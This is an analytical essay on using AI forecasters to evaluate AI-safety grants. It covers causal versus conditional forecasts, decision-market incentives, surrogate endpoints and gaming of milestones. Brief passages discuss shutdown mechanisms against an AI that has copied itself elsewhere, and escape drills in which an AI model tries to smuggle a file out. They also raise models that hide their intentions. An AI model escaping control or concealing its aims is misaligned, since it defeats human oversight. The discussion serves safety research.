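| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside body uses or cites its proof-of-training work | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | $154,000 |
| Transluce | Two labs or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
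| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | $56,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supports | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

Three of these bear directly on strategies for a world where alignment fails. ControlAI and PauseAI US campaign for restraint, and the GPAI Policy Lab wants to prove what a training run did, which inspectors would need to do under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose. But the last column doesn't rank them, because the value of a percentage point of probability depends on the value of the outcome. A donor who thinks ten signatures in Congress matter twice as much as 250 in other legislatures should prefer PauseAI US, even though each point costs more there.

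The gain also depends on how many signatures FutureSearch chose as the threshold for success. Its forecaster put ControlAI's qualifying total at 120 to 130, and expected $250,000 to add 25 to 45 signatures by the deadline. The published forecasts roughly fit a bell curve for the final count, with a standard deviation of 90 and a mean of 225 signatures without a grant and 297 with $1 million. On that model, the $1 million grant adds 72 signatures whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 250, this raises the chance of success by 31 percentage points, but it would add only 15 points with a threshold of 150 and 10 with a threshold of 400. If a donor compares ControlAI's gain with another campaign's, the difference could come from where the thresholds were set.

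Forecasting the number of signatures would avoid this. The tool can make numerical forecasts that give a range for each alternative, according to its documentation (FutureSearch's *Decision*).

Partial grants looked like better value than full ones in all three cases that FutureSearch described in detail. The first $250,000 raised ControlAI's forecast chance from 39% to 54%, at about $17,000 per percentage point. The remaining $750,000 added 16 points at about $47,000 each. For the GPAI Policy Lab, the cost per point rose from $50,000 to about $200,000. If a point is worth the same for both groups, a donor with $1 million would still gain the most by giving it all to ControlAI, because even its later points cost slightly less than the GPAI Policy Lab's first ones.

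Some of the most useful findings were facts the forecaster uncovered rather than probabilities. Timaeus, a research group seeking $589,000, gained only 3 points because the forecaster discovered that it had merged into a larger non-profit with its own money. A donor can confirm this in an afternoon, without waiting to see what happens by 2028.

### Two meanings of "if I fund it"

A grant can be evidence that a project is good as well as a cause of its success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all proposals are strong and half are weak. Strong ones succeed 60% of the time without a grant and 70% with one, while weak ones succeed 10% of the time without and 20% with. The grant adds 10 points in either case. If a donor funds 80% of the strong proposals and 20% of the weak ones, then 60% of the funded projects succeed and 20% of the others do. The gap is 40 points, and 30 of them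 come from the donor choosing stronger proposals.

An outsider who hears about a grant should treat it as evidence that the proposal looked strong. The donor can't learn this from their own decision to fund it, because they already know what made it look strong. They need to know only what the money would do.

The difference can reverse the apparent advice, as it did in the forecasts that made disabling a power-seeking AI look dangerous. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than $1 billion, with and without a US legislative pause on frontier training before the end of 2026. Claude answered 62% with a pause and 8% without one. It gave such a law only a 1.5% chance and reasoned that Congress would pass it so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make a disaster likely. The forecast was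 reasonable, but it was no use to a legislator deciding how to vote because it didn't isolate the effect of the pause itself.

FutureSearch tries to isolate the causal meaning through instructions. It tells the forecaster to imagine being "in the room with the decision maker", who will decide soon, and to treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster should count every consequence of the choice, including the reactions of other people, but shouldn't treat the choice as a clue about the world. FutureSearch thinks this works if four conditions hold:

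- one specific person is deciding, not a committee;
- that decider supplies the relevant context;
- the decision is soon;
- the decision is hard to reverse.

A grant from a single donor usually meets all four. A national pause meets almost none of them, since hundreds of legislators would share the decision, it might take years, and a later Congress could undo it. FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own pause example. The method is therefore much better suited to a donor deciding whether to fund PauseAI US than to a government deciding whether to enact the pause that the group wants.

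It is also unclear whether "what the money would do" includes the effect of a gift on other donors. FutureSearch allows for other donors stepping in when it forecasts what would happen without the gift, and its forecast for a $1 million gift to ControlAI includes the encouragement that a large public gift gives other funders. Some of the 31 points may therefore come from other people's money. If two donors each claimed the whole effect of a project they had funded together, their claims would add up to more than the project achieved. A donor can exclude the encouragement to other funders by telling the forecaster to assume the gift is anonymous.

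FutureSearch describes the approach as "not grounded in theory but in practice". Its evidence that the instructions work is that the forecaster's reasoning resembles a good human adviser's. This is some evidence, because a reader can see whether a rationale confuses cause with correlation, but it doesn't show that the forecaster gets the size of an effect right.

### Why conditional prices mislead

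Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in decision markets. A decision market is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action under consideration. Traders bet on the result of each action, the decision-maker picks the action with the best price, and everyone who bet on the other actions gets their money back.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that letting prices decide a choice does not ensure that they reflect its causal effect, even though nobody's private motives then affect the choice. In its example, the organisers will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, and a contract on that coin pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, which you think is 59% likely, or always lands tails.

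Coin A is the better choice, but a bet on coin B is worth more. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organisers will flip it, and you will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers will flip A instead, and you will get your money back. A speculative grant proposal could attract a high price for the same reason, if traders expect to find out how good it is before the funder decides.

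Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe in such a market. A reader replied that the distortion shrinks when a trader's own bid could trigger the action, because the trader would then be left holding a bad coin. If so, the market might still rank the best action first, even if it misprices unlikely actions.

Conditional markets can also reward lying. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems likelier to finish a project on time. The market stands at 60% for A and 80% for B, while an expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If the expert only corrects A's price, the manager hires B and the correction earns nothing. If the expert also pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and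 the expert gets paid for improving the forecast for A.

The manager can remove the incentive to lie by sometimes choosing at random. Each developer gets at least a small chance of the job, and the market divides the score for each developer's forecast by that developer's chance. Suppose the market pays experts for reducing the Brier score of its forecasts. Moving A from 60% to 70%, when 70% is right, reduces the score by 0.01 on average. If A has a 10% chance of the job, the expert gets paid one time in ten but receives ten times as much, so the average is still 0.01. Pushing B from 80% to 69% now costs the expert an average of 0.0121, however unlikely the manager is to hire B, which is more than the expert earns by correcting A's forecast.

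Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of honesty is possible only if every available action has some chance of being selected. The funder must therefore sometimes make a grant that looks worse than the alternatives. It can make such grants rarer only by risking larger payouts, because the market must multiply an option's scores by 100 if that option has only a 1% chance of selection.

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed decision markets, is less worried. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that prices differ from causal estimates only when the decision-maker knows something that the traders don't. The simplest remedy is to let insiders trade or let the market decide directly. As a further safeguard, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be accepted, since cancelling a good change does less harm than making a bad one.

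A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the contracts would also have to depend on the decision being random, and for grants they probably would. Suppose traders think a funder is 80% likely to approve a proposal, and the funder then rejects 5% of approvals by lot. The total chance of rejection is 24%, and the lottery accounts for only 4 points of that. The price of a contract that stays in force after any rejection would mostly reflect the funder's private doubts. Hanson's 2006 design avoids this by rolling two dice and letting a coin decide the policy if both show one. Prices that apply only in those cases estimate the policy's causal effect, but traders get their money back 35 times out of 36, so few would bother to research such a bet.

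*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a way to avoid random choices. The decision-maker obtains a private signal about the options, such as an independent reviewer's opinion, and pays experts for predicting that signal. Their pay then doesn't depend on which action the decision-maker picks, so they gain nothing by steering the choice. A grantmaker could commission a confidential review of every proposal and score forecasters within a week. But this rewards forecasters for agreeing with the reviewer, so if they all overrate a fashionable project, the forecasters will still score well.

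An AI forecaster that earns nothing from its predictions has no financial reason to lie. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that people can ask such a system for a causal forecast, even though nobody can grade the answer properly. The donor then avoids the problem of a dishonest expert, but still has to find out whether an honest answer is right.

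### What a fair test would take

Across all 18 proposals, full funding raised the average forecast by about 14 points, from 33% to 47%. To see how a different forecaster would answer, FutureSearch gave three of the questions to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with the same background and instructions about causation. For projects that received no grant, Claude's forecasts were higher than FutureSearch's by 16 points for ControlAI (55% against 39%), 4 for Transluce (25% against 21%) and 17 for the GPAI Policy Lab (28% against 11%). Claude's forecast for the GPAI Policy Lab without a grant was also higher than FutureSearch's forecast for it with $2.47 million.

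Neither system clearly did better research. Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and described an evaluation of the campaign as independent, although a disclaimer at the top said that its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff. But Claude also found two facts in the GPAI Policy Lab's favour that FutureSearch had missed. The lab's chief executive sits on the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, and the EU had just begun to enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

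Two forecasters can disagree about a project's chances and still agree about how much a grant would improve them. FutureSearch reported Claude's forecasts only for the case without a grant, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two also disagreed about the gains. These forecasts are cheap enough that a donor could run several systems on every serious proposal and set aside any gain that one system predicts and the others don't.

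The results in 2028 will only partly test the forecasts, because each project will follow only one of the three funding scenarios. If a donor gives ControlAI the full $1 million and it reaches 250 signatures, the 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, whether the forecast without a grant was 10% or 69%.

Pooling the 18 proposals wouldn't reveal much either. The forecasts add up to about 5.9 successes if this donor funds none of the projects and about 8.5 if it funds them all. Even if the outcomes were independent, chance would often move either total by two. They probably aren't independent, because the forecaster lowered many of its estimates on the same assumption, that governments and AI companies seldom give formal credit to outside work. If that assumption is wrong, many of the forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

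A proper test would assign grants at random and compare success rates. The standard formula for the number of projects in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with a grant. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 40% to 55%, n is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, so the test needs about 170 funded and 170 unfunded projects. For a rise from 40% to 45%, it needs about 1,530 of each.

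A funder could measure what its grants change by approving the best proposals, declining the worst and drawing lots for those in between. Comparing projects that donors chose with those they rejected wouldn't measure this, as the example of the invented donor with a 40-point gap shows. With 34 borderline proposals a year, the lottery would take ten years to reach the required number, plus the time for the last projects to finish. Several funders could reach it sooner by pooling their lotteries. Some losing projects would find money elsewhere, so the lottery would measure the effect of one funder's grant, which is also what FutureSearch forecasts, and not the effect of having money at all.

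### How good AI forecasters have become

On questions whose answers don't depend on a hypothetical choice, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

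AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FutureSearch's system came fifth, and the company's bets on Kalshi had earned 6% on $100,000 since June. These results are better evidence of FutureSearch's accuracy than its own assurances, although luck can account for much of the profit from three months of trading.

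People still dispute the stronger claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It added that one earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, which suggests copying. The institute acknowledges that the human comparison grows less reliable with age. Good Judgment also cited the large lead that Metaculus' professionals had held over bots, but by Wilson's latest count that lead has almost disappeared.

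An AI forecaster has no market to copy on whether safety groups will adopt a camp's projects, so it has to work out the answer itself. Grant questions also run much longer than most questions in these contests. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested models on 1,499 questions that all closed within about ten weeks of the forecasters' research. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an average Brier score of 0.134. Giving every question a 29% probability, the share of answers that were Yes, would have scored 0.207. The grant forecasts cover 29 months, and nobody yet has a comparable record for questions of that length about small organisations.

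AI can also do much of the work of writing forecasting questions and deciding their answers. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch used AI agents to do both. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and discarded almost 90% of them. They estimate that about 96% of the remaining questions were sound and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly, based on a sample of 100 that a human expert checked. By comparison, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. Outside forecasters accepted only about three-quarters of another sample. They found most of the rest trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

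A 5% error rate in rulings would have little effect on a test of grants. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a true gain of 15 points would look like 13.5. Automatic rulings could make large trials much cheaper to run, since the human expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question.

Forecasts are already cheap enough that more people can afford them. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, and got an answer of 7% in five minutes. A rival system from the company Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. Their agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right. A team of human superforecasters could have charged tens of thousands of dollars for the same advice. The forecasts in the grant study cost even less than Alexander's, at about $1 each.

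### Forecasts that change no decision

Even cheap forecasts are wasted if funders ignore them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a bare probability doesn't show how a decision would affect the outcome. They recommend asking what would happen under different policies, but this is good advice only if the answers estimate the policies' causal effects. An official who asked for conditional forecasts and received Claude's 62% and 8% would have been better off with no forecasts.

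Distrust is another obstacle. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers could use market prices to choose a policy. Those with reason to suspect that traders were manipulating the market used the prices too little and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating anything. A donor who suspects that a company's forecaster flatters applicants, or that grantees are pursuing the scored outcome for its own sake, may ignore good forecasts along with bad ones.

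Unwelcome forecasts are also easy to explain away. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's forecast was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement had recently put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, decided the question was probably too unusual for AI forecasters to answer well. Alexander admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's failure to trust AI forecasters.

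The excuse has some merit, given how little anyone knows about AI forecasts of rare political events. But Alexander didn't need it, because a 1% chance isn't in itself a reason to stop. A grant that raised the chance of an effective treaty from 1% to 2% could be far better than one that raised the chance of two official citations from 78% to 81%. The treaty's supporters should have asked how much their next million dollars would raise its chances, which is the kind of question FutureSearch's grant tool is meant to answer.

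A forecaster who works with Preseen suggests in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. A funder could at least measure whether forecasts change its grants. Staff would write down how much they intended to give each applicant before opening the forecasts, then record any changes and the reasons for them. Noticing because of a forecast that an applicant had merged with a richer organisation would be worth more than $57. If staff read all 54 forecasts and changed nothing, they would know after one round of grants, without waiting for 2028, that the forecasts had not affected their decisions.

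## Does success on near-term milestones say anything about the final outcome?

A funder who changes a grant because of a forecast assumes, first, that people who forecast signatures and laws well can also be trusted about catastrophe, and second, that more signatures and laws make a catastrophe less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the first assumption in a large tournament. Doctors and economists have tested their own version of the second, in fields where they can eventually compare early measures with the final outcome.

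### Accuracy and estimates of extinction risk

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions covered subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with some about outcomes a couple of years away and others about outcomes as late as 2100. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median specialist put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

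The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Accuracy was measured on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best group and the worst, a gap that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

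This tested Sempere's Faustian bargain, which gives the most weight on long-term questions to the people who did best on short-term ones. If short-term accuracy is unrelated to risk estimates, that reweighting leaves the combined estimate roughly unchanged.

The test was weak, though, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat algorithms that always predicted no change or extended the current trend. Such questions hardly measure the ability to foresee an abrupt change, which is the skill that matters most for forecasting a catastrophe.

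The forecasters most and least concerned about AI also gave broadly similar answers. A reader of the institute's announcement quotes its report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. A result can help show which group is right about 2100 only if the groups gave it different probabilities, so an event that both thought was 30% likely would not help.

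Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about the speed of AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
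| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists by a factor of about 65, the ratio between the products of the two columns. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

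A forecaster can be wrong about the speed of AI progress and still be right about its danger. In a survey after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption about AGI, the specialists' estimate was still six times as high.

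*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the camps differ mainly about the distant future because people look for confirming evidence once they no longer risk embarrassment. This would explain why the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only at long range. But a worried forecaster could also sincerely believe that AI will seem manageable until it is much more capable. Someone who accepted Anthropic's warning that pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones at first would forecast the same way, and the tournament results can't distinguish the two explanations.

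Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute also paid participants for predicting one another's answers. The participants who predicted best gave lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters led because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they may just have known their colleagues' opinions. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a Yes would favour the specialists, but again mainly on timing.

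A funder may not need to decide which group is right before making the next grant. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The institute didn't ask how much of that share should go to preparing for failed alignment.

### A heart drug that met its milestone

The second assumption is that success on the milestones is evidence about the final outcome. Doctors had to confront a similar assumption in the 1980s when treating heart attack survivors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that heart attacks often damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, so drugs that suppressed extra beats seemed likely to save lives.

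The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. Doctors admitted only patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug in an initial test, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

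The investigators stopped both drugs early and continued with a third, moricizine. They had to stop that trial too, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it. Yet a confident forecast that these drugs would suppress extra heartbeats would have earned an excellent Brier score.

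### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year the first two drugs failed, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, argued that a correlation with the final outcome isn't enough. The surrogate must capture everything the treatment does to that outcome. Once doctors know how the surrogate has changed in a patient, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's risk. In symbols:

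λ_T{t; S(t), x} = λ_T{t; S(t)}

Here T is the time at which the final outcome, such as death, occurs, and λ_T is the rate at which that outcome occurs at time t among patients who haven't yet had it. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to time t, and x is the treatment. A second condition, λ_T{t; S(t)} ≠ λ_T(t), requires the surrogate to provide some information about the outcome. A surrogate that is correlated with the outcome can satisfy this second condition without satisfying the first.

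The heart drugs raised the death rate, so unless having fewer extra beats is itself harmful, they must have affected the heart in some other way, which the investigators couldn't identify.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare two blood-pressure drugs, but a poor one when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the time a shutdown takes in a drill might be a fair way to compare two shutdown mechanisms at one company, but not to compare a shutdown mechanism with a treaty.

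A surrogate that fails in one setting may still work in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. If one badly designed pause in AI development made things worse, it would be a similar mistake to conclude that every pause would.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard it can be to define a surrogate. Researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting to count deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that the cancers it left out were hardly ever fatal, but narrow enough that the cancers it included were equally dangerous in screened and unscreened women. Anyone who counts "serious" AI incidents faces the same trade-off. A narrow definition may exclude the incident that leads to disaster, while a broad one may count a minor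 breach at a well-prepared company the same as a major one elsewhere.

### Predicting nine years of employment from eighteen months

Surrogates can also work well. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combined several early measures to estimate the long-run effects of a job training programme for people on welfare in California. In Riverside, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Data on 13,725 people at three other sites showed how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to employment over nine years.

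Researchers first use the other sites to build a formula that predicts long-run employment from the early measures. They then apply it to everyone in the Riverside trial and subtract the control group's average prediction from the programme group's. In the simplest version, this is the same as multiplying the programme's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the formula and adding up the results.

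Over the full nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with a simpler estimate that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Early data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The simple estimate was too high at eighteen months because the programme's effect started large and then faded. The index corrected for this using evidence from the other sites on how much early employment mattered in the long run. With only three months of data, however, the index was much too low.

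The method depends on three assumptions. W stands for whether a person was in the programme, S for the early measures, Y for the final outcome and X for the person's characteristics beforehand. S(1) and Y(1) are the results the person would have with the programme, and S(0) and Y(0) are the results without it. ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X. Among similar people in the trial, who got the programme had nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this.
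- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X. The early measures capture the programme's whole effect on the final outcome, as Prentice's criterion requires.
- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P is the group a person belongs to, Riverside or the other sites. The early measures predict the final outcome equally well in both.

Athey and colleagues could check the last two assumptions because they had the nine-year results. With eighteen months of data, surrogacy held up well. After accounting for the early measures, being in the programme predicted only 0.4 points of extra employment, too little to distinguish from zero. Comparability failed, since employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere. The final estimate was still close, so a small violation doesn't necessarily make the estimate useless.

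Without these assumptions, however, the researchers could learn very little from the early data. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4 if they dropped surrogacy, and from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4 if they dropped only comparability. They also prove that nobody can test the assumptions when the trial's final outcomes are missing, which is when people need the method.

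*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the index on nine trials in poorer countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped. It wasn't noticeably less biased when its formula predicted the final outcome better. This suggests that it is risky to choose AI milestones only by how well they predict catastrophe, because milestones that predict it well may still miss a strategy's effects.

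Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefit. This is sensible for cash grants and deworming, but the heart trial shows why it would be dangerous for any treatment that could do serious harm.

### Testing a pause and a shutdown mechanism

A pause in AI development could violate surrogacy much as the heart drugs did. It might reduce the risk by giving researchers more time, but also increase it in ways that forecasts of whether a pause happens wouldn't measure. Companies might stockpile chips and make a sudden leap when the pause ends, or development might move to a country with weaker safeguards. For example, a pause might lower the risk from participating companies from 12% to 7%, but raise the risk from everyone else from 3% to 9%. If these risks are independent, the total risk rises from 14.6% to 15.4%, even though the campaign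 for a pause achieved its milestone.

A change can improve early measures and still worsen the final outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes people use a service more at first but later leads more of them to leave. The paper notes that this can happen even when the early measures capture the treatment's whole effect, if something unobserved influences both those measures and the outcome. For a pause, that unobserved factor could be how careful the companies already were.

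More milestones would help, because each can capture another way the pause affects the risk. Besides whether the pause happens, a funder could forecast the number of stockpiled chips and the size of training runs in countries outside the agreement. But someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each milestone, and there is no data from worlds where alignment failed to estimate those weights.

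For a shutdown mechanism, comparability is the harder assumption to justify. Nearly all the evidence would come from systems that don't resist being stopped, so the relationship between stopping time and harm might not hold for a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

A shutdown mechanism could also change people's behaviour. Staff who trust it might run riskier experiments. They might also hesitate to act themselves, as OpenAI's staff may have done when its automatic stop failed in September. A test that measured only the mechanism's speed would not detect either effect.

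### What drills, war games and past disasters can validate

Drills have outcomes that researchers can measure, although they can't show how a catastrophe would end. If four AI companies each allowed fifty unannounced attacks by testers trying to smuggle out a harmless file, researchers could record how long each company took to notice the attack, order a stop and carry it out, and whether the file escaped. They could then use the results from three companies to build a formula that predicts escapes from response times, and test it on the fourth, as Athey and colleagues did with Riverside.

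If the formula worked, a funder would have evidence that faster stops contain this type of attacker. The evidence would be more convincing if the attacker were a capable AI model instructed to escape, since it might try attacks no human tester would think of. But a model that attacks on request may not behave like one that hides its intentions.

War games mainly test whether people can make decisions under pressure. In 2019, US health officials ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, about a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of protective equipment. Both problems returned when COVID-19 arrived the next year, because the government hadn't fixed them in time. For AI exercises, a funder would therefore learn more by checking how many of the faults found in one exercise were fixed by the next than by counting exercises.

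The final outcome of a past disaster is known. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their preparations for epidemics, ranked the United States first in 2019. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Many other high-scoring countries also had high death rates, which made the index seem almost worthless before researchers adjusted for those countries' older populations and more thorough counting of deaths. After the adjustment, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, although the United States remained an exception. An index of AI readiness could have the same strengths and weaknesses, and nobody could make such adjustments before a disaster.

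Disasters can also reveal harms that a milestone would miss. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button shortly before the reactor exploded. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core as the rods entered. A checklist would have recorded that the reactor had a shutdown system, but not that using it could make an unstable reactor more dangerous. Engineers had noticed the effect at another Soviet plant three years earlier, so a test under the right conditions could reveal such a fault before a disaster.

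The closest precedent for an international pause may be the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off more than fifty explosions before the end of the year, including the largest in history. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Someone judging the pause in late 1961 would probably have called it a failure, but two years later they might have called it a step towards the treaty. One case can't settle which judgment is right, but it is a reason to forecast what each side is preparing to do when a pause ends and whether they are still negotiating.

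## How the price, the ruling and the milestone can be gamed

Once a funder relies on AI milestones, people who want a grant or a winning bet may have a reason to fake early results, unlike the heart patients and welfare recipients in those trials. They can move the price of a forecast, influence the ruling, reach the milestone without doing the work it was meant to measure, or steer the funder towards an easy question. Researchers have measured how easily people can move prices, but the evidence on gaming AI safety milestones is mostly indirect.

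### A $3 bet on the extinction statement

In May 2023, a Manifold user opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The user already knew that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was preparing one. Other traders had no evidence of this and quickly pushed the price for May from 50% to 10%. The market had so little money in it that bets of about 300 mana (Manifold's play money), worth $3 at the time, made the price spike.

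Several people in AI research who had seen or heard about the statement bought Yes shares. They wanted to keep buying cheaply, so some agreed not to push the price above 55%, and others filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some traders that the price was high only for fun. Astral Codex Ten expects insider trading to make prices more accurate, but if that were all it did, the price should soon have approached 100%. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but still put the chance of a May release at only 55% the day before the statement appeared. The price reached 92% on the final morning, after a signatory who had waited for the statement's web page to go live started buying.

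The Center for AI Safety feared that an early leak would spoil the launch, because it still needed time to recruit signatories and prepare for the press. It asked the market's creator to delete the market. The creator sold their shares and passed the request to Manifold, which declined. The creator then hid some comments, which drew more attention to the market. A market on an unannounced shutdown drill could spoil the drill in a similar way, since staff who saw the price jump would expect it.

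### Experiments on moving prices

Many economists used to think that manipulation hardly mattered, because other traders would profit by correcting it. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter studied markets that included manipulators. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can improve accuracy, because the chance to profit from the manipulator's mistakes attracts informed traders.

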